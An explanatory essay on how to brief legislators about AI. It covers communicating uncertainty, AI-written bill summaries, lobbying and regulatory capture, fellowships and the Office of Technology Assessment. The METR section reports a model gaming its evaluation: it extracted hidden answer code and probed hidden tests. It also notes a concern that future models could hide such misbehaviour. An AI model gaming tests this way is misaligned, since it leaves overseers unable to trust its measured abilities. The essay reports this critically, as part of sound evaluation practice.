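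Budescu and colleagues (2014) then ran a larger study in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers everywhere interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean something less probable and "very unlikely" something more probable. When the researchers put the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", readers came closer to the intended meanings and distinguished better between the terms. A table at the back of a report is less useful because few readers will turn to it mid-sentence.

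A briefing on AI could easily put numbers beside its words for probability. If the briefing describes a model only as "unlikely" to help a novice make a biological weapon, one aide may think of 30% and another of 2%. The number also needs a time period and a definition of the event. A 5% chance each year, if it stays the same, becomes about a 40% chance over ten years, so two experts who seem to disagree may just have different periods in mind.

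But many questions about AI safety have no measured probability. The IPCC can draw on more than a century of temperature records, while an estimate of the chance that people lose control of an AI system is mostly a judgement. "This expert puts it at 10%" is still better than "a real possibility", as long as the briefing makes clear that the figure is one person's judgement and explains its basis.

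### Uncertainty and disagreement

Explainers sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear losing the reader's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found that giving a numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while a vague verbal warning that the figure might be wrong lowered it more. García Martínez advises briefers to say how certain they are of each claim, and she thinks parliamentarians are suspicious of people who merely sound confident. She has no data on this, but the experiments support her at least when the uncertainty is about a number.

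Disagreement between experts is harder to present than error ranges. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed studies of uncertainty in science communication and found that error ranges mostly had neutral or positive effects on audiences, while reports of experts disagreeing tended to have negative ones, such as lower trust. Hiding a real dispute doesn't solve the problem, because the reader is likely to hear about it from a lobbyist. It is better to say what the experts agree on and exactly where they disagree.

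On loss of control, a briefing might say that specialists broadly accept that developers can't fully predict a model's behaviour, but disagree about whether, and how soon, future systems could escape human control. It should then give the reasons on each side, because "some experts are worried and others are not" leaves a legislator to choose by reputation or party. If a survey of specialists exists, the briefing should also say how common each view is, so that one dissenter and one representative of a large majority don't look like an even split.

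In *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, Bosetti and colleagues (2017) gave negotiators at the 2015 Paris climate conference a summary of what climate models predicted for 2100. The negotiators gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs. Showing them each model's estimate alongside the overall range moved their beliefs further towards the forecasts. Seeing the separate estimates may have convinced them that the range came from several serious forecasts rather than a single vague one.

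When the researchers repeated the experiment with business students, the format made no difference. Anyone who had tested only students would have concluded that the format didn't matter. This is a good reason to try a briefing on a few legislative aides before sending it to all of them.

### When readers think they understand

Scharrer and colleagues (2017), in *When science becomes too easy*, found that people who read popular science articles became more confident in their own judgement of the claims, and less inclined to rely on an expert, than people who read articles written for experts. This drawback of clear writing could be a problem for legislators, because knowing when to ask for help is a large part of technical literacy.

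Psychologists call a related error the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants rated themselves lower after having to write out, step by step, how the devices worked. They had mistaken familiarity with a device, or the ability to use it, for knowledge of its mechanism. A legislator who uses a chatbot every day could easily make the same mistake.

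Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) applied this to politics in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. They asked Americans about policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After trying to explain how a policy would work, participants rated their understanding lower and took less extreme positions on it. People who instead listed their reasons for supporting or opposing a policy didn't become more moderate. In another experiment, explaining a policy made people with strong views less willing to give a small bonus to a campaign group on their side.

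The result was attractive because it suggested an easy way to reduce polarisation, but it has not held up well. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran three preregistered replications with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again reported that they understood a policy less after trying to explain it, but their positions stayed as extreme as before.

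The part that survived is still useful to anyone who briefs policymakers. At the end of a meeting, the briefer could ask an aide to explain, step by step, how a criminal could misuse a model after its developer publishes the weights. An aide who gets stuck at the safety filters learns that they don't know whether the filters stay in place. People who run their own copy can often remove them. The aide may not change their opinion of the bill, but they may have a better question to ask the committee.

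### Facts and first-hand use

Another way to explain AI is to let people use it. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv compared this with giving people factual information in an experiment with 1,500 workers, published in the *British Journal of Political Science* in 2026. The information sharply changed the workers' views about the use of AI in government decisions, while experience of working with AI had little effect.

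The experiment studied workers, not policymakers, and measured an opinion rather than knowledge. It therefore supports only the modest conclusion that using AI is no substitute for being told about it.

There is a simple statistical reason to expect this. Suppose an AI system that screens welfare claims makes a serious mistake in one case out of 50. A minister who tries it on 20 cases has about a 67% chance of seeing no mistake at all:

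0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

The minister would leave impressed, even though the system would treat about 2,000 people in every 100,000 wrongly. Those 20 cases also wouldn't show whether the mistakes fall mostly on one group of claimants, because that takes records of many cases.

A demonstration can work better than ordinary use if it is built around a fact. For example, a briefer could state how often a chatbot invents legal citations, then give an aide five citations and ask which are false. The aide would remember the exercise, and knowing the rate would keep them from concluding too much from five examples.

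### One test result in one sentence

Explainers face these choices together when they condense a difficult result. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, published an evaluation that tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It isn't how long the model can keep running. A model might take 20 minutes to finish a task that would take a programmer two days.

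METR gives a model software tasks of many different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a skilled person would need for the task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, more than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it packed code into its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

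| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

A model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30% and a time horizon shorter than 40 hours. Counting it as success gives a rate of 70% and a horizon longer than 40 hours. Leaving out the four cheating attempts gives a rate of three out of six and a horizon of exactly 40 hours.

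None of the three ways to count the tasks where the model cheated is obviously right. The model might have solved some of them without cheating, so counting them all as failures may be too harsh. Counting them as successes gives it credit for finding the answer key. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks, and the interval then runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

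Here is a misleading sentence that a hurried aide might write:

> An independent test found that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, can work for more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, without human help.

An accurate sentence needs only four more words:

> Testers at METR could not reliably measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete. Their estimates ranged from 11 to over 270 hours of human work, depending on how they scored its cheating.

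The most important change is from "found" to "could not reliably measure", because that failure was the main result. The range replaces the single figure for the same reason. Presenting 11.3 hours as the answer would look more cautious than presenting 270, but it would also be wrong.

"Hours of human work" keeps readers from thinking that the model ran for 270 hours. "Software task" limits the claim to what METR tested, since a model that writes good code may be poor at negotiating a contract. The mention of cheating explains why the estimates differ so widely, and a legislator interested in safety would also want to know about it.

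The accurate version also omits "independent". METR calls its evaluation independent, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. A reader who saw only "independent" would probably assume OpenAI had no such right.

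The accurate sentence still leaves out the 50% success rate, the intervals, and METR's overall judgement that the model's abilities on software and research tasks were not far beyond those of the best existing models. METR based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI. A legislator with time for a second sentence would find the judgement more useful than the intervals.

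Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a scale that reads 130 pounds when a person steps on it barefoot and over 3,000 pounds when they wear boots. The proportions are about right, since the scale reading and the test result both rise roughly 23 or 24 times, and the analogy makes it easy to see that the reading is unreliable. But readers may assume that the barefoot weight is the true one, which would make 11.3 hours the correct answer. The analogy also puts the fault in the scale, though the model's behavior during the test was part of the problem.

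One part of METR's reasoning is especially easy to reverse in a short summary. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was so open, because it suggested OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to hide their misbehaviour. A briefer would miss this by writing "the model cheated, so OpenAI's safeguards failed", or by welcoming a lower cheating rate the following year without asking how OpenAI had achieved it.

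### Summaries written by AI

Many aides now leave this kind of condensing to a chatbot. In the summer of 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office submitted an amendment summary that included a timestamp and the words "Claude responded" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A staff member had pasted in the chatbot's answer without cleaning it up. Representative Keith Self's office has built its own AI tool to summarise bills, according to the Committee on House Administration.

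The largest known test of such summaries in Congress gave poor results. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's nonpartisan research agency, has only 12 analysts to write the official summaries of bills and can't keep up. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee on 25 June 2026 that CRS had tried AI on about 1,000 bills. Less than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). *Mix and Match*, from First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress, adds that CRS used six products and that its staff reviewed 3,000 summaries.

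Some committee members took the figure as proof that AI can't summarise legislation, which is more than the test supports. Neither account names the six products. First Branch Forecast reports that CRS used free versions. Donfried's written testimony dates the testing to fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024, while FedScoop reports that it took place over two years. If the written testimony is right, the models were nearly two years old by the hearing, and the results are weak evidence about the best models now.

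The figure also combines four standards. Legis1, a news service on Congress, reported that under 3% of the summaries met CRS's "accuracy standards", which makes it sound as if 97% contained errors. A summary could be accurate and still fail for being incoherent or irrelevant. If 40% of summaries met each standard, and passing one had no bearing on passing another, only 2.6% would meet all four:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.026

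The real standards probably overlap, so this is only an illustration. CRS would need to publish a pass rate for each standard and each product to show what went wrong. It would also help to know how many first drafts by human analysts pass the same review, ideally when the reviewers don't know who wrote each draft.

Summarizing a bill is harder than shortening its text. Donfried explained that a CRS summary has to explain how a bill would change existing law, and much of that law isn't in the bill. A bill might read, in full, "strike '10^26' and insert '10^25' in section 2". A chatbot given only those words could repeat them perfectly and still leave out that the change would bring many more AI models under the law.

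CRS has since turned to smaller tasks. Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that AI might help identify bills about to reach the floor, so that analysts can summarise those first. This seems a sensible use of an unreliable tool, because an analyst can quickly spot a wrongly listed bill. Newlen (2026), in *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*, tells Congress that bill summaries remain the top priority for AI at the Library of Congress, which includes CRS. He asks for a platform for adapting models to legislative data, including confidential material.

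Newer models may do better. In fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, CRS plans to test different products from the ones that failed: ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) compares the output of six newer models with the official explanations of 15 bills in Romania's Senate. The comparison is useful for research, but an official explanation usually argues for the bill, so a model could match it closely and still give legislators a one-sided account.

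Until better results are available, an aide who uses an AI summary should check the bill itself to confirm whom the law covers, what it requires, when it starts and what it exempts. Exceptions need the most care because it can be hard to notice when a summary leaves one out. A summary of California's law, for example, might mention the duty to report a model's deception but not the exception for tests designed to provoke it.

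## Who should supply the explanations?

Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that lawmakers want to regulate. Congress can't easily hire them because, as Transformer points out, companies such as Google, OpenAI and Nvidia offer salaries and shares it could never match. Most other people who offer to explain AI want something too. ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, trade associations want lighter or more uniform rules, and academics may want research funding. A legislator who refused to hear from anyone with an interest would hear from almost nobody, and would miss facts that only developers have. It is more realistic for legislators to ask what each source is likely to leave out and who could notice the omission.

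### Money and access

US law requires companies to disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year*, an analysis by a group that campaigns against the technology industry's political influence, adds up the 2025 disclosures of eight large technology companies and reaches $71 million. The total leaves out Anthropic, whose spending appears in Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. These are the figures for six of the companies most involved in AI:

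| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | Up about 8% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6 million | Up nearly 12% |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | Down 2% |
| Nvidia | $5.0 million | Nearly eight times as much |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | Up more than 330% |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | Up nearly 70% |

Meta hired 89 lobbyists, about one for every six members of Congress. But much of its lobbying spending probably had little to do with AI, since it also lobbies on matters such as children's safety online. The growth rates of the AI companies' lobbying spending look dramatic partly because they started low. Anthropic, for example, must have spent only about $0.7 million in 2024.

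Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for work specifically on AI in 2025. This figure covers clients in every industry, so it overlaps with the $71 million and the two can't be added together. Spending has kept rising. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, on subjects that included export controls and AI safety standards. The disclosures list such subjects, but not what the lobbyists said about them.

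Companies can also gain influence in ways that don't appear in lobbying totals. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million of their own money to President Trump's political action committee, more than eight times what OpenAI spent on lobbying. Officials can move into the industry. Cédric O became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral after serving as France's digital minister. Companies also pay for research. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements that let academics draw a technology company's salary while publishing under a university's name. A committee that invites a professor as its independent witness should therefore ask who else pays them.

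Campaign groups have less money, so they rely more on briefings, constituents' letters and draft bills. Philanthropies usually reach lawmakers by funding other organisations' courses, research or fellowships. Philanthropy and business can be hard to separate. Google's charitable arm, for example, supported Apolitical's courses for public servants.

### Seeing the problem through the industry's eyes

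Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, say that regulatory capture occurs when industry influence leads to a policy that harms the public interest. A company can influence a regulator without capturing it, for instance by persuading it of something true and useful. In information capture, a regulator relies so heavily on companies for information that it comes to see the problem as they do. This can happen without bribery or lying. A developer might publish only its favourable test results, steer every meeting towards the risks it already knows how to manage, or send an agency more technical material than its few specialists can read.

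Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, meaning industry influence over which questions policymakers consider, which came up in 15 interviews, compared with 13 for direct advocacy, 10 for influence over academics and 9 for the management of information. Most did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were worried about the industry's influence.

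These counts show which methods experts had noticed, and the researchers may have prompted some answers by first showing the experts a list of methods. The researchers also didn't approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Still, one of the experts' examples shows why technical literacy matters. During negotiations over the EU's AI Act, companies tried to raise the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. A legislator who didn't know what the threshold measured might have taken this for a technical correction.

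Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. The economist George Stigler's 1971 theory predicts instead that established companies will seek strict rules to keep out competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from AI may expose the public to capture instead. The same law could be weak and still keep out competitors. For example, a large developer might support a licence that small rivals can't afford, then lobby for licensing tests that its own models will easily pass.

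Birhane and colleagues searched 100 news articles for 27 methods of capture and found 249 instances. The most common justifications for capture were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest requires a lighter approach. They call the situation an emergency but acknowledge that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs. The instances are useful as a catalogue of what to look for.

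*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined what companies tell regulators. US agencies often invite written comments from anyone before they act. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. If companies were overwhelming agencies with technical evidence, their comments should have cited a lot of it.

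A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments of the same length from universities and civil society organisations cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

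This is good evidence against one form of information capture, but a company can influence an agency without citing sources. If only one firm has run a test, a regulator may have no way to check that firm's uncited claims about it, which could make the regulator more dependent on the firm. Some of the sources categorized as "websites" may also contain technical evidence, because companies publish many of their own reports online. And the study covers only public comments, not lobbyists' in-person meetings with officials.

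Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", people who widen the choices open to policymakers, because they cite every kind of source. That is too generous, since a campaigner can cite many kinds of source in support of a single conclusion. Civil society groups also cite themselves. Just 38 commenters made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and nine universities. An official judging whether a source is one-sided would learn more from these citation habits than from whether the source is a company or a charity.

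### Results that nobody has repeated

Even an honest adviser can pass on a finding that is wrong. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that AI research has too few safeguards against this, and that the resulting confusion helps companies. They define a "signal-to-noise ratio":

Signal-to-noise ratio = papers with reproducible findings / papers with irreproducible findings

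A finding is reproducible, in their definition, if an independent team reaches it again with a modified method or different data. If 60 papers out of 100 pass this test, the ratio of reproducible to irreproducible papers is 60/40, or 1.5. If only 25 pass, the ratio is 25/75, or about 0.33, and a policymaker who trusted a paper picked at random would be wrong three times out of four. A company with its own researchers could more easily tell which papers are sound, and could choose which ones to show the policymaker.

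Nobody knows the real ratio for AI. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams point to other fields, such as psychology, where a large project replicated only 36% of 100 findings. They also show that annual publications in information and computer science rose 72% between 2019 and 2024, which leaves less time to check each one. They use that whole field as a stand-in for AI and describe their figures as only indicative.

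Their main warning comes from economics. In 2010, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that linked high government debt to slow growth, and governments that wanted to cut spending cited it. Other researchers later found errors in its calculations. EU countries had agreed to limit debt to 60% of GDP in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, so that limit can't have come from the paper, though Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams report an argument that the paper supported the same limit in a European treaty. Some governments may have used the paper to defend cuts they already wanted. Better research would not have stopped them, but it would have given their opponents a stronger reply.

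Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams recommend that AI researchers register their plans in advance, use larger samples and publish negative results. A simple example shows why registration and negative results matter to a regulator. Suppose that a safety filter does nothing, and that a useless filter has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If its developer runs 20 separate tests, the chance of at least one pass is:

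1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

A developer that ran 20 tests and passed only one could publish that pass without saying anything false. A regulator who knew about the other 19 tests would see that one pass in 20 is what luck would produce.

These reforms would probably help, but nobody has shown that they reduce capture. They also can't solve the problem of access, because an outside team can't repeat an experiment on a model that only its developer can run, however carefully the developer has described the experiment. And a result can be reproducible but answer the wrong question, as when a company repeatedly tests a model for the risks it handles best.

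Regulators already receive a lot of recent, unchecked work. In the comments that Tran and colleagues studied, 42% of citations to research articles were to preprints, which researchers release before peer review. Regulators who refused to read preprints would be badly out of date, but they could ask whether anyone outside the original team has repeated a result. This is a stricter test than peer review, since reviewers rarely rerun an experiment.

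### Fellowships

A fellow can stay in an office long enough to answer questions that come up while staff draft a bill, whereas a briefing ends after an hour. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places technologists in the offices of members of Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship instead trains mid-career people who already work in Congress or the administration. The foundation also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with activities including dinners and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

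Private money pays for much of this, which makes fellowships attractive to offices with small budgets but is also the main reason they are criticised. Transformer reports that some critics think the fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. Even without instructions from a funder, a fellow who hopes to work for an AI company may hesitate to recommend a rule the company opposes, and a fellow who hopes to join a safety charity may be too quick to recommend one the charity favours.

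Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, sees private fellowships as broadly positive, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". His objection is convincing, because the strongest argument for the fellowships is that Congress hasn't provided an alternative. Until it does, an office that would otherwise have no specialist is probably better off with a fellow whose funding it knows about.

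Fellowship programmes would be easier to judge if they published their funders, the offices where they place people, and the jobs fellows take afterwards. Fellowships would look like a way to build public expertise if most fellows stayed in government, but the critics would have a better case if most left for the companies their offices had been regulating. The same records are needed for the UK government's fellowships that bring people from industry into the public sector for a year.

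### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress faced a similar dilemma in the 1960s, although its members then worried more about the government's own scientists than about companies. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees relied for advice on the same scientists who had designed a programme and would spend the money. Representative Chuck Mosher later said that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". In 1972 Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment to give it advice of its own. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, by the Congressional Research Service, quotes both men in its history of the office.

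The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) answered to a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. The director was a nonvoting member, and the chair alternated between the House and Senate. A report usually began with a request from a committee chair, who could also submit one on behalf of the committee's senior member from the other party. The board could also request work, as could the director after consulting the board. OTA's staff then defined the question with the help of contractors and panels of outside experts. Other experts reviewed the draft, and the board approved the report before its release. Reports set out the options for Congress without recommending one.

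OTA produced about 750 reports and other papers, or roughly 33 a year. For most of its last decade, Congress let it employ up to 143 staff. At the end it cost about $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. That is less than two-thirds of what the eight companies Issue One examined spent on lobbying in 2025.

There is little proof that this work changed laws. The Congressional Research Service says that OTA's assessments helped shape laws on energy, health care and other subjects, but gives few details. *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, a commentary published in The Scientist as OTA was closing, says only that a report "occasionally" had a clear, identifiable impact. Committees tended to ask for reports on subjects they already planned to act on, so a law that followed a report might have passed anyway. OTA may also have stopped bad ideas from becoming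 bills, which would be even harder to trace.

Critics gave several reasons to close the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Its reports could take 18 months or more, and sometimes appeared after Congress had made its decision. Representative Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee responsible for its budget, acknowledged that OTA did good work but argued that other agencies could do the same. Many Republicans also thought it was biased towards the Democrats, who had controlled at least one chamber throughout its existence. The most bitter dispute was about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan. Three outside reviewers had praised OTA's study of the plan, though Heritage thought they were unsympathetic to missile defence.

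A neutral office that advises on AI could face a similar dispute. A board with equal numbers from each party can stop one side from choosing all the questions, but the answers may still help one side more than the other. A report that found a popular safety test worthless, or a feared danger unlikely, would make the office enemies even if it were right.

Republicans won control of both chambers in the 1994 elections and wanted to shrink the government, starting with Congress. One proposal would have moved OTA's work to the Congressional Research Service with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million. A Senate committee objected that this would harm the research service, and the merger never took place. OTA closed on 29 September 1995. Congress didn't repeal the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by appointing a new board and paying for staff. The House voted $6 million for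 this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million.

### Its successors and counterparts

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) began assessing technologies before it set up its current technology team in 2019. In 2001 Congress provided up to $500,000 for a trial assessment, and the following year, after consulting 35 outside experts, GAO reported on the use of fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. It published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. OTA's much larger total of 750 also includes background papers and workshop proceedings. Kosar calls the GAO team "better than nothing", though not a full replacement for OTA.

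Germany's parliament has kept its own office of technology assessment, which is run by researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The office published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT's release. This shows that such an office need not be as slow as OTA's critics said, though one fast study doesn't show how long the office usually takes. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) specialises in briefings of a few pages, which outside experts review before publication. A busy member is more likely to read a briefing than a full assessment, but a briefing has less room to explain an unfamiliar subject.

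The UK's AI Security Institute has the deepest knowledge of frontier models because its staff test them. The government exempted it from the usual limits on civil service pay so it could compete for specialists. But it is part of a government department, and Parliament can't direct its work. An MP who doubts a minister's account of a model can read what the institute publishes, but can't commission a study from it as a congressional committee chair could from the Office of Technology Assessment. The institute also depends on developers for early access to their models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

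| Office | Staff | Independence | Speed | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA (closed) | Up to 143 employees, plus contractors | Board with equal numbers from each party | Often 18 months or more | Committees of Congress |
| GAO technology team | More than 100 | Part of Congress's audit body | About a year for its first assessment | Congress |
| German office | Researchers at a scientific institute | Outside the government, under contract to parliament | Six months for its study of generative AI | Members of parliament |
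| POST | Small team, with doctoral students on placements | Board of MPs, peers and outside experts | Usually months, for short briefings | Both Houses of Parliament |
| AI Security Institute | Technical specialists on higher pay | Part of a government department | Can test some models before release | Ministers and officials |

The AI Security Institute would be the best choice for testing whether a particular model can help someone break into a computer network. POST would be better for explaining the result to an opposition MP, because it serves the whole of Parliament and doesn't have to defend the government's policy. The institute could supply the technical findings, and POST could check the explanation with outside specialists who had no part in the tests.

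### Many generalists or a few experts

A legislature with a limited budget has to divide its spending between teaching its existing staff and hiring specialists. Teaching costs more than it appears to, because it uses staff time as well as paying for teachers. A one-day course for 500 aides takes 500 working days, which is more than two years of one person's time. Aides also change jobs, and what they learn about AI goes out of date. A specialist who stays can keep up with the subject and answer the same question for dozens of offices.

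But chips, biological weapons and safety tests usually need different specialists, which is a good reason to put them in one office that everyone can use. If Congress shared Graves's $100 million equally among its 535 members, each would get about $187,000 a year, perhaps enough for one specialist. Most members would get someone who knew only one part of the subject, and those who didn't care about AI might spend the money on something else.

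Relying on a small group of experts is also risky because the whole legislature may adopt a mistaken assumption they share about safety tests. Aides with some technical literacy can partly guard against this by asking what an expert's conclusion depends on and whether other specialists disagree. An office like OTA, which worked only on request, would also depend on aides who knew what to ask.

For Congress, the case for hiring experts first is stronger. GAO already has a team to build on, and its specialists could teach the aides who handle AI bills, using recent questions from other offices. Companies would still have to supply facts that nobody else has, such as how many tests they ran and which ones a model failed. The specialists could check those answers and ask campaigners and rival companies what was missing. The specialists would have less to gain from a vote than companies or campaigners,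 but they would still depend on legislators for their budget, as OTA's staff discovered.

A part-time legislature with 160 staff can't write these explanations alone. Several small states could pay for one office together, with a board drawn from both parties in each state. Their legislators often consider similar bills, so an explanation written for Wyoming would need few changes before an aide in Maine could use it.

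## Does better technical understanding lead to better policy?

Even an expert office with no stake in how legislators vote would be worth its budget only if understanding AI better led them to write better laws. Nobody has shown that it does, partly because nobody can yet say with much confidence which AI laws are good.

Besides a law's results, cost and workability, researchers could ask whether it survives in court and how soon legislators have to amend it. All of these measures can mislead, especially when a law is only a year or two old:

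| Measure | What would count in a law's favour | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The harm becomes rarer than it would have been without the law | Serious AI incidents are rare, and sponsors may disagree about the aim |
| Cost | Companies and agencies spend little compared with what the public gains | Companies supply most of the figures and have reason to overstate them |
| Workability | Officials can tell whom the law covers and whether they comply | Officials may find the problems only after years of enforcement |
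| Survival in court | Judges uphold the law | A weak law may survive because nobody bothers to sue |
| Later amendment | Legislators only need to update details | Legislators may also weaken a law that works, under pressure from the companies it binds |

Counting amendments to a law can't show whether they improved it, as Colorado's experience illustrates. The state passed a broad AI act in 2024. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the US Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, the governor signed a replacement that relies on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Anyone who thought the original unworkable would call this a correction, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed important safety and testing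 requirements.

Most AI safety laws are too new to have produced results, so the closest evidence comes from older studies of whether educated people govern better.

### Do educated leaders govern better?

Comparing countries whose leaders have more or less education would prove little, because a prosperous country may produce more educated leaders. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by comparing growth before and after leaders died in office, since the timing of such a death usually has little to do with the economy. According to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*, they used 57 deaths and found that growth was 31% more variable than normal afterwards. More variation can mean faster growth in one country and slower growth in another, so the result suggests that leaders matter but not which leaders are better.

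Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011), in *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, extended the method to education. They used data on more than 1,000 leaders between 1875 and 2004, and included leaders who left office because of terminal illness. A blog post, *Do educated leaders matter?* (2011), quotes their main figures. Growth fell by 0.713 percentage points after the departure of a leader with a postgraduate qualification, and by 0.05 points after the departure of a leader without one. The difference is:

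0.713 − 0.05 ≈ 0.66 percentage points

If growth stayed 0.66 points lower for five years, the economy would end up about 3% smaller than otherwise, which is a very large effect for one person's education.

A leader's death makes the date of their departure close to random, but not their education. Leaders with postgraduate degrees may also have had richer parents or better advisers, or governed different kinds of countries. Besley and Reynal-Querol found in *Do democracies select more educated leaders?* that democracies were about 20% more likely than autocracies to select highly educated leaders. Democracy alone probably doesn't explain the fall in growth, though. Jones and Olken found that individual leaders have the strongest effects in autocracies, so if most educated leaders govern democracies, losing one should matter less on average.

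Carnes and Lupu (2016) reached the opposite conclusion in *What Good Is a College Degree?* They also studied leadership changes caused by chance, along with close elections to the US Congress and audits of Brazilian municipalities that the government picked at random. In close elections, a few votes decide whether a district gets a graduate or a non-graduate, so the two groups of districts should be otherwise similar. Picking municipalities at random prevents auditors from looking only where they already suspect corruption. Politicians with college degrees did about as well as those without, or worse. They didn't govern more prosperous countries, pass more bills or do better at elections, and they were no less likely to be corrupt.

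Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers grouped leaders by education. Besley and colleagues' figures separate leaders with postgraduate qualifications from everyone else, while Carnes and Lupu separate college graduates from non-graduates. A leader with only a first degree would be in the less educated group in the first comparison and the more educated group in the second. Few leaders die in office, so reclassifying some of them could change the result considerably. The outcomes differ too, since members of Congress can pass more bills without raising incomes.

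Carnes and Lupu have the stronger case against treating a degree as a sign of a good leader, because they found the same result in three kinds of data, and each would need a different flaw to produce it by mistake. But neither team measured whether leaders understood the subjects they had to decide on, and a president with a doctorate in law may know nothing about AI. The studies are therefore more a reason not to assume that education improves government than a test of technical literacy.

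### Legislators with scientific training

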